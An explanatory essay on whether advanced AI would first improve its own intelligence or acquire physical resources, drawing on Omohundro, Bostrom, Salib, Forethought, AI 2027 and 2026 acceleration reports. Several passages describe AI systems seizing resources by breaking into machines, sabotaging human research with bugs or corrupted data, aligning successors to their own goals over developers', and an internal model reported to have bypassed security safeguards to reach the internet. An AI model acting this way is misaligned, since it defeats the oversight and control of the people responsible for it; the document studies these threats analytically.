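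The civilisation would have to gather its resources before waiting, because the expansion of the universe will carry other galaxies out of reach. Settlers could try to send distant matter home, but Sandberg and colleagues calculate that only about 8% of the reachable mass would be left after powering the trip. The wait might not be unpleasant, since a mind running on a computer could switch itself off and experience a trillion years as an instant. Once the temperature stops falling, the civilisation would have no reason to delay using its resources any longer.

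In practice, the gain would probably be much smaller than 10^30. Below about 10^−8 kelvin, further cooling no longer makes stored data more reliable. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, which Sandberg and colleagues suggest as another sensible time to start computing. A joule will then power about 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool before computing. According to the paper, a computer doesn't have to release its entropy into the background radiation. It can put the entropy into anything that isn't already as disordered as possible, and today's universe is full of such things.

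For example, suppose a civilisation has one hot object and one cold object. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, and the engine can power a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the cold object. This can continue until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits the machine can erase depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of outer space, so the civilisation would gain nothing by waiting for space to cool.

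Waiting would make sense only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Even after exhausting its own matter, it could seal cold background radiation in a container and use the temperature difference between the radiation and its warmer matter. It could build more containers from any extra material, even inert material. Bennett and colleagues therefore see the cooling of the universe as an extra reason to take control of matter, including matter that looks worthless.

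Their argument removes the long sleep from the aestivation hypothesis but strengthens the case for gathering resources. It also applies to final uses other than computing, such as galaxy-sized works of art. They admit that their model leaves out some effects of an expanding universe, such as the falling density of the background radiation, and that these could undermine both their argument and the original one.

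A civilisation could also expand without giving up computing at home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes one that does most of its computing in a small, efficient region while sending probes that need few resources to nearby stars. Sending probes even to other galaxies might interrupt that computing for only a few hours, based on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures.

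## Would an advanced AI choose to go on improving itself?

Physics allows enormous growth, but an AI might not want to pursue all of it. Most growth models assume that each gain goes back into producing the next one. An AI could stop improving long before it reached a technical limit if it had no need for more intelligence, or if it expected a smarter version of itself to work against it. The people in charge of it could also stop it.

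### Steps that help with almost any goal

The main reason to expect an AI to keep going is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. The AI researcher Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves and acquire resources unless something specifically counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a short version of the argument, which rests on four premises:

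1. **The AI acts to achieve a goal.** It makes no difference what the goal is or how the AI works inside.
2. **Improvements last.** An AI that finds a better algorithm will perform better from then on.
3. **Resources are useful for nearly everything.** More space, time, energy and matter make almost any goal easier to achieve.
4. **Goals need protecting.** A later version of the AI with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones and might even work against them.

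The first two premises give the AI a reason to improve itself, and the first and third give it a reason to acquire resources. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that breaks into other machines and steals resources to play more chess. He thought it was hopeless to forbid self-improvement. An AI with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code, for instance, could build another agent to do the calculations it couldn't do itself.

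*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a more cautious version, in which these steps are useful for many goals and situations but not all. Intelligence uses resources such as time and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He expects an AI to value extra intelligence most if its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence.

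His argument that an AI would acquire resources applies in more situations. Once an AI can launch self-copying probes, collecting distant resources would take so little effort that even small benefits would justify it. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for it, or to build computers for working out better plans for it.

We can't infer from this which activity comes first or when either one stops. Similarly, food and sleep help with almost any career, but that doesn't determine when someone will eat or sleep. The abstract of Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) describes a universal principle by which such systems allocate physical and computational resources. That fits the effort-allocation model, where the order depends on what the AI already has and how hard it would be to get more.

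### A successor with other goals

The fourth premise can conflict with the second, since an upgrade that makes an AI more capable might also change its goals. Omohundro expected AI systems to study themselves carefully before making changes. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks many would decide against it. He argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable maker for the same reasons that it threatens people. (He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how an AI would behave, whether or not it has feelings.)

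Suppose an AI trained to make paperclips builds a smarter successor and copies its own reward system into it. If that system credits each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal. The first AI could avoid this by having both share a single reward system. Their goals could still differ, because AI systems often learn goals that were only correlated with reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while the second discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that. The first AI would then regard its successor as a failure, even though the successor would produce more paperclips.

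Salib describes a case in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected the surplus keys. An AI that wanted to pass on goals it had learned this way would first have to find them among billions of parameters, which people can't yet do reliably.

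A mathematical result gives some support to his concern. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic check can always decide correctly whether a proposed update to an AI is an improvement. Their proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. They also constructed a series of updates that each raise the measured score while lowering the true one.

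However, the theorem doesn't rule out safe self-improvement. An AI could accept only the changes it can prove are improvements, though it would miss some good ones. This would probably slow its progress. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), formal results on preserving goals apply to idealised agents under certain conditions, and researchers don't know whether goals would survive many rounds of revision in systems based on language models.

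The forum essay *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument as Salib but draws a stronger conclusion. It holds that no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals, so a fast takeoff of misaligned AI is impossible unless the AI can ensure that its successors share its goals. But people are capable agents, and they are building more powerful AI despite this risk. The risk gives an AI a reason to hold back, but other reasons may outweigh it.

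### Adding hardware instead

An AI could also become more capable without changing what it has learned, by running on faster chips or making many copies of itself. Its goals would presumably stay the same. This is the most important objection to Salib's first claim, because these methods alone could make an AI much more capable. In Forethought's simulation, more copies and faster thinking account for the entire 900-fold increase in research labour.

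Salib replies that large groups often behave in ways their members didn't intend, as companies and governments do. A copy could also become a rival if its goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". He accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but says an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice and stop. A mind running much faster might also develop new priorities.

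These replies show that copying and speeding up carry some risk, but not that they are nearly as risky as training a new mind. Copies needn't become rivals if the AI cares about how much metal gets bent rather than who bends it. An AI can also rent chips instead of building a factory. His argument is therefore much stronger against new training than against self-improvement in general.

The risk that an upgrade will replace an AI's goals could change the order in which it pursues intelligence and resources. Suppose a software upgrade would double what an AI can achieve but has a 30% chance of replacing its goals, which the AI counts as a total loss. The upgrade multiplies its expected achievement by 0.7 × 2, or 1.4. If the same effort spent on chips would raise its achievement by 50% with no such risk, the AI should buy the chips. Software becomes the better choice only if the risk falls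 below 25%. Even a small risk adds up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 5% chance of replacing the original goals, they have about a 60% chance of surviving ten upgrades.

An AI worried about its successor might therefore shift to acquiring resources while its software could still improve a great deal. The shift might be temporary, because the AI could use the extra chips to run more copies of itself to study how to preserve its goals. If this research reduced the risk from 30% to 10%, the software upgrade would be worth 1.8 and the AI would go back to improving its software.

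A commenter on the forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that an AI that can neither control nor delay its successors might try to get as much value as it can before they replace it. It would then switch early from improving itself to using its resources, even though it could still have become much more intelligent.

### Would AI systems know to stop?

Salib's second claim is that AI systems will recognise the danger in time. He considers three abilities, which could appear in any of six orders: improving AI, understanding the risk of doing so, and aligning a more capable AI with one's own goals. If alignment comes first, the AI has no reason to pause. If an AI understands the risk but can't yet solve alignment, it should stop and work on alignment.

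He expects AIs to understand the risks of self-improvement first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to solve alignment. Most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, but only a few can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the risks of self-improvement but wasn't very good at machine-learning research. AI has since taken on a growing share of Anthropic's research, so understanding the risks evidently hasn't stopped AI systems from helping to build their successors. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, because companies decide what today's systems work on. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* acknowledges that a company could punish a model for refusing, or keep trying until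 it agreed.

An AI might also not care whether its goals survive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model can make its successor loyal either to the model's own values or to those its developers specified. The aligned answer is to follow the developers, even if the model's own preferences disappear. An AI that actually had this attitude would lack Salib's reason to hold back. The same paper quotes a passage from AI 2027 in which an AI called Agent-4 does have such a reason, but it continues the project and researches how to align Agent-5 to itself.

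Even an AI that wants to protect its goals may not need a complete solution before it continues. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that it could build a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust, and let the successor do the same. The essay also predicts that AI systems will do more alignment research in months than the whole field has done so far. If so, the pause might be short. But small steps don't guarantee safety, because in the series that Moser and colleagues constructed, the AI gets steadily worse even though every update passes the test.

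### How much is enough?

How much risk an AI should accept depends on its goal. Suppose one AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it already has a 99% chance of succeeding. A smarter version could raise this to 100% at most, so an upgrade is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the goal is below 1%. A second AI values every extra paperclip equally, and an upgrade would let it make 1,000 times as many. If the only alternative were never to upgrade, it should accept any risk below 99.9%. Salib's argument therefore applies much more strongly to AI systems with modest goals than to those with unlimited ones.

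A limited goal doesn't necessarily limit resource use. Bostrom points out that if the first AI's goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could keep checking whether it had really made them. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. To make it stop, its designers would have to make it count resource use as a downside, or have it accept a 99% chance of success as good enough.

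The second AI could also wait until upgrades are safer. If it expects to make paperclips at a steady rate for a billion years, it would lose only one ten-millionth of the total by waiting a century. That delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one percentage point. So a patient AI with unlimited goals may have the best reason to pause, if nobody overtakes it in the meantime.

An impatient AI has less reason either to wait or to invest. For example, suppose that an AI has 100 units of resources and two periods in which to use them. Each unit it invests in the first period becomes three units in the second. A patient AI values a unit used in the second period at 90% of one used now, and an impatient AI values it at only 20%. The best choices are:

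| What the AI wants | Patient AI uses now | Impatient AI uses now |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with every unit worth the same | 0 | 100 |
| More, but with each extra unit worth less (logarithmic payoff) | 53 | 83 |
| 60 units in total, as soon as possible | 60 | 60 |
| 150 units in total | 75 at most | 75 at most |

In the first row, an invested unit is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, to the patient AI, so it invests everything. The same unit is worth 0.6 to the impatient AI, so it invests nothing. An AI that needs 60 units can use them immediately and has no reason to invest the other 40. One that needs 150 must invest at least 25, however impatient it is.

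The investment could be better software or more chips. If it means creating a successor with a 30% chance of having different goals, the first, patient AI should still invest, because each invested unit is worth 0.7 × 2.7 = 1.89 to it, compared with 1 if used now. For an AI that valued the second period at 40%, each invested unit would be worth 1.2 without the risk but 0.84 with it, so the risk means it should use everything now.

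An impatient AI might keep expanding into space even though growth there slows down. Bostrom considers an AI that cares exponentially less about later dates. Resources gained in 100 million years would be worth almost nothing to it today, but so would the resources it would spend then to get them. Launching one more probe could therefore still be worthwhile when that time came. Impatience discourages an investment mainly when there is a long delay between spending resources and benefiting from them.

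### One decision-maker or many

An AI with no serious rivals can wait to improve itself because it faces no arms race. Bostrom calls such an agent a singleton and lists reasons why it might choose not to develop a technology. The singleton might have no use for the technology, discount the future too heavily to invest in it, or have made a binding promise not to build it. It might also worry that the technology would threaten its own stability, as a smarter successor could. But Bostrom expects a singleton to have reasons to acquire resources almost without limit, so it might stop improving its software and continue to expand.

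Competition makes a pause harder. The argument is that a developer that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Rodriguez says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that each week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez also reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

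Whether competition forces everyone to continue depends on what the winner would gain. Suppose two developers each get 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a developer that holds back alone gets nothing. If a developer that races alone gets 5, each does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone brings only 3, perhaps because the winner would probably lose control of what it built, each does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, and Salib suggests that AI development may be closer to it. Restraint is then stable once both sides trust each other, although that trust is still difficult to establish.

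Salib's third claim is that AI systems could manage this better than people. At first, only a few might be able to improve themselves. They might let each other inspect their code, or predict what an identical copy would do. But he recognises that understanding another AI's code may be hard. Checking a successor's goals is difficult for much the same reason. AI systems that could understand each other's code well enough to trust a pact might also be able to check their successors, and would then need the pact less.

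He also accepts that people would probably continue to build better AI whatever the AI systems agreed. He suggests the systems might try to prevent this by sabotaging human research, for example by adding bugs to code or corrupting data. Participants in role-playing exercises have described similar behavior in comments on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*. In one exercise, the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. In another, an American AI refused to work on new capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress. These exercises are weak evidence about real AI systems because people played the AIs.

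A lead over rivals would give an AI more freedom in how it improves itself. Another commenter argues that a lead of a few months could be enough for it to do so carefully, as long as it still moved faster than everyone behind it. If the lead were only days, it would be much harder to be careful without being overtaken.

### Can people stop it?

For now, people decide whether to keep improving AI, and some companies have slowed down despite the competition. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to get onto the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait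 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

The 14-day wait is short, but it sets a minimum generation time. If every new model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. By Ord's theorem, a fixed minimum rules out a singularity. But the rule applies to only one company, which can keep using its older models during the wait.

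These examples show that some pauses are possible despite competition, but they are much weaker evidence that a company could stop for years. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in June that Anthropic itself wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

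Governments could make coordination easier. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on capability growth, with antitrust exemptions where necessary. He prefers checkpoints, where a model must meet safety requirements before it can advance, to an open-ended pause. Mark Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) calls for immediate limits in response to a joint statement by heads of state.

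Making a limit last is also hard. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will never help with certain actions. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. According to the paper, such a guarantee would probably be extremely difficult to achieve, and it could make AI more dangerous by preventing people from correcting a system's goals.

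Whether intelligence or resources grow first could depend on what people choose to limit. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI can exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each threshold. If such a limit didn't cover chips, robots and power stations, companies could continue to build them while AI's intelligence stayed at the limit. Amodei warns that authoritarian governments could secretly break an international agreement. Because large data centres are much easier to detect than better algorithms, governments might restrict hardware instead, while software continues to improve on existing chips.

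## Do intelligence gains and resource growth come one after the other?

If nobody restricts either software or hardware, the order of intelligence gains and resource growth depends largely on how long each kind of improvement takes to have an effect. A better training method can affect the next model within months, whereas a chip factory ordered today won't produce anything for years. This difference in timing is the best reason to expect two distinct phases.

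### How long each loop takes

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought gives rough delays for its three feedback loops, and the chance that each would accelerate by itself once AI had automated it:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, much less for fine-tuning | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | 65% |
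| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% |

The chances leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Suppose AI took over all three kinds of work on the same day, and a new chip factory took two years to build. If each cycle of the software loop took three months, the loop could complete eight cycles before the factory opened. If each cycle tripled the software's efficiency, the total improvement would be about 6,600-fold, or nearly four orders of magnitude. The median run of Forethought's simulation has a larger gain, around six orders of magnitude in about two years. The first new factories would open just as those rapid software gains were ending.

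AI will probably automate the software loop first, which would widen the gap. AI companies can study their own researchers at work and generate the training data they need. Chip engineers mostly work for other companies and pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, so an AI has less to learn from. Chip-making experiments also need physical equipment, and chip production needs advanced robots. A company that wants the fastest progress would therefore start with software, then move on to chip design and then factories as the quicker gains ran out.

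But delays can vary within a loop. NVIDIA can often send a new chip design straight to existing factories, while a research advance at ASML can't be used until someone builds and installs new machines. Some software work is slow too, such as gathering data from physical experiments or adapting algorithms to a new kind of chip. The gains from adapting algorithms can't arrive before the chip does, so software progress couldn't finish first even if most of it came early.

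Forethought also expects the earlier loops to keep running after the later ones start. It finds three scenarios fairly plausible:

- **Gradual:** Software and chip research are too weak to accelerate by themselves. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as AI and robots build more chips, so intelligence and industry rise together.
- **Bumpy:** A software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and the chip loops gather speed only after a lull.
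- **Rapid:** Software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making so much that new chips arrive before progress noticeably slows.

Only the bumpy scenario has a visible break between software gains and industrial growth. Even there, the new chips make AI more intelligent during the industrial growth period.

### Why resources don't wait

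Intelligence gains can lead to resource growth much faster through revenue than through construction. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Unless a company keeps its improvements secret, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, it can sell a better product almost immediately and spend the income on chips, long before it runs out of ideas for software. Its suppliers can start expanding when they see the orders coming.

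The two phases also overlap more when many actors move at once. Forethought thinks a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the AI computing power and most of the leading companies. An explosion that depends on factories would favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and perhaps the Gulf states. A country that is behind in algorithms could therefore build factories and power stations while the leader is still improving software. Both kinds of growth would then be under way somewhere in the world throughout, even if each actor went through two fairly distinct phases.

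Owners can also redirect resources within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59% the following week. Researchers gave more chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. So a halt to one line of AI research needn't free many chips for other purposes. This was a short episode at one company, but a similar response is likely wherever researchers have more experiments waiting than chips to run them.

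### The dates in AI 2027

AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, puts dates on a similar sequence. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

| Date in the scenario | AI research | Physical resources |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain develops AI to speed up its own research | It builds the largest data centres in the world |
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithms improve 50% faster | The world's AI computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year |
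| March 2027 | AI becomes better at programming than any human | The same growth continues |
| September 2027 | AI becomes better at AI research than any human, and each week brings about a year's progress in algorithms | A shortage of chips for experiments holds the research back |
| 2028 | Superintelligent AI advises the government | AI directs the construction of robot factories in special economic zones |

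Resource growth runs through the whole table and doesn't wait for the robot factories of 2028. OpenBrain's data centres come before the research surge of 2027 and make it possible. A companion forecast has the world's computing power for AI growing tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Even at the height of the surge, the AI researchers would get more done with more chips. In 2028, AI begins to run heavy industry as well.

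In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had, mostly because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that their more recent updates again project a singularity fairly soon.

Delaying the research surge would change how much it overlaps with resource growth, because more physical growth would happen first. If computing power kept growing 2.25-fold a year, a three-year delay would give the world about 11 times as much of it when the surge began. Robots and power stations would also have more time to develop.

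### How much faster research has become

The strongest evidence on whether such a surge has begun comes from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

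The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4.

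METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its guess that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This pattern fits the start of a software-led period, when intelligence gains speed up while resources grow at their usual pace.

The finding also allows a rough estimate of how far growth has shifted towards software. On Forethought's earlier figures, training compute grew by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms improved by 0.48, so software supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute. Suppose that Anthropic used to follow these averages, that its test scores rise in step with orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that its training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year. To double the overall pace, software would have to supply 1.61 of the 2.26 orders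 of magnitude gained each year:

| Pace compared with before | Software's share of growth |
|---|---|
| 1 (the old pace) | 42% |
| 1.3 times | 56% |
| 2 times | 71% |
| 3 times | 81% |

Even at the top of METR's range, larger training runs would supply about a fifth of the growth. The assumptions are crude, and the second is especially doubtful because nobody knows exactly how test scores relate to effective compute. But the calculation suggests that Anthropic has moved towards software-led growth, though software does not yet supply almost all of the gains.

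METR's result is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on other work, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before publication, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. In informal polls, employees reported that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

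New methods can also cause a jump of this size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began to focus on reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the earlier jump doesn't explain the new one. But a similar change in methods could explain part of it, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

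On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies to a speed-up that Anthropic either observes or expects, and the company cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, made by people with access to data that outsiders can't see. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

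*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI released in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

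These success rates don't measure how much faster research is going. Researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of people's time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a figure closer to overall progress. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, its leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although the success rate on short tasks doubled in seven months. The two index figures cover different models and periods, so the comparison is rough.

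OpenAI's data also show that software progress depends closely on chips. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown significantly. In separate survey questions, staff said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the best coding agents for three months. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers see both AI labour and chips as scarce, which is hard to reconcile with a software phase that needs no new hardware. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

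People who follow the field disagree about whether this matches AI 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the twofold speed-up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam argues that AI is falling behind it, because the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Both could be right, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and an assistant can be very useful without completing long projects alone. But the surge in AI 2027 eventually requires AI that can do research without people, so Naam's evidence matters more for what comes next.

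### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do on all the chips sold so far. That capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips run agents better, and Epoch expects the growth to slow.

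Even at the new rate in the first estimate, hardware sales double every nine months, so the industry adds more computing power each year than the year before, and resources are not levelling off. But sales are growing more slowly in percentage terms while research at Anthropic seems to be speeding up, which fits with software progress outpacing hardware growth for a period.

Neither estimate shows what people use the chips for. The same chip can train a new model, run AI researchers or answer customers' questions, and only the first two feed directly into self-improvement. The estimates also leave out mines, power stations and robots, so they can't show whether a broader industrial expansion has started. People still run most of the factories, and the figures don't measure how much AI contributed.

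If the total stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year during a two-year software surge, it would end up about six times as large, a gain of 0.8 orders of magnitude. If software improved by six orders of magnitude over the same period, hardware would account for about 12% of the combined gain. If software stopped after three orders of magnitude, as in the bumpy scenario, hardware's share would be 21%. A large software explosion could therefore come close to a first phase of pure intelligence gains even with chip factories running as usual, but only if AI companies couldn't use their new income and abilities to get chips faster.

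### Starting first, peaking first and finishing first

In the clean two-phase sequence, intelligence gains start before resource growth, peak before it, and end before it begins. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

Whether intelligence gains start first depends on which resources count. AI companies were rapidly buying chips years before AI did a noticeable share of their research, so the claim that intelligence gains start first is false for resource growth in general. It is much more plausible if it compares only AI-driven research with AI-driven industry. Agents at OpenAI now complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks that people give them, while robots can do only some factory work and can't yet build a factory without people. A sharp fall in the time it takes to build a chip factory, or a sharp rise in what each worker there produces, would suggest that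 industry was catching up. If either happened while AI research still depended heavily on people, even the narrower claim would be doubtful.

Software gains will plausibly peak before resource growth does. In the median calculation, software improves fastest about three and a half months after full automation, when training efficiency doubles roughly every 18 days. The number of robots might take a year to double at first, and its growth would peak years later.

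Overall intelligence gains could still peak later than software gains. Forethought thinks it is at least conceivable that chip production could eventually double within days. If it did, effective compute would grow faster than at the height of the software surge, and intelligence gains might peak at the same time as resource growth. Nobody can tell yet whether the extra chips would add much to intelligence by then.

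No data from 2026 show a peak in either intelligence gains or resource growth. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. To detect a peak in software progress, researchers would have to separate it from the effect of new hardware. They could measure every few months the least computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount fell more slowly for a year or more while chip production was still speeding up, it would be good evidence that software progress had peaked first. An ordinary capability score wouldn't be enough, because new chips raise it too.

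Chips and data centres are already growing in number, so resource growth has begun before intelligence gains have ended. The gains could still end before AI-run industry takes off. For that to happen, software would have to reach its ceiling, and additional chips would have to stop making AI more intelligent, before robots could build factories on their own. This does not happen in any of Forethought's three scenarios.

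A lull in AI progress wouldn't establish even the weaker version. The next gains might depend on factories that take two years to build and models that take months more to train, so an observer would have to wait at least that long to find out. A quicker test would be to train a model with the best existing algorithms and ten times as much computing power. If the larger model was clearly more capable, resource acquisition could still increase intelligence. If it was no better and the owners kept building data centres, an observer could check records of what the new chips were running to see whether the owners had moved on to final use.
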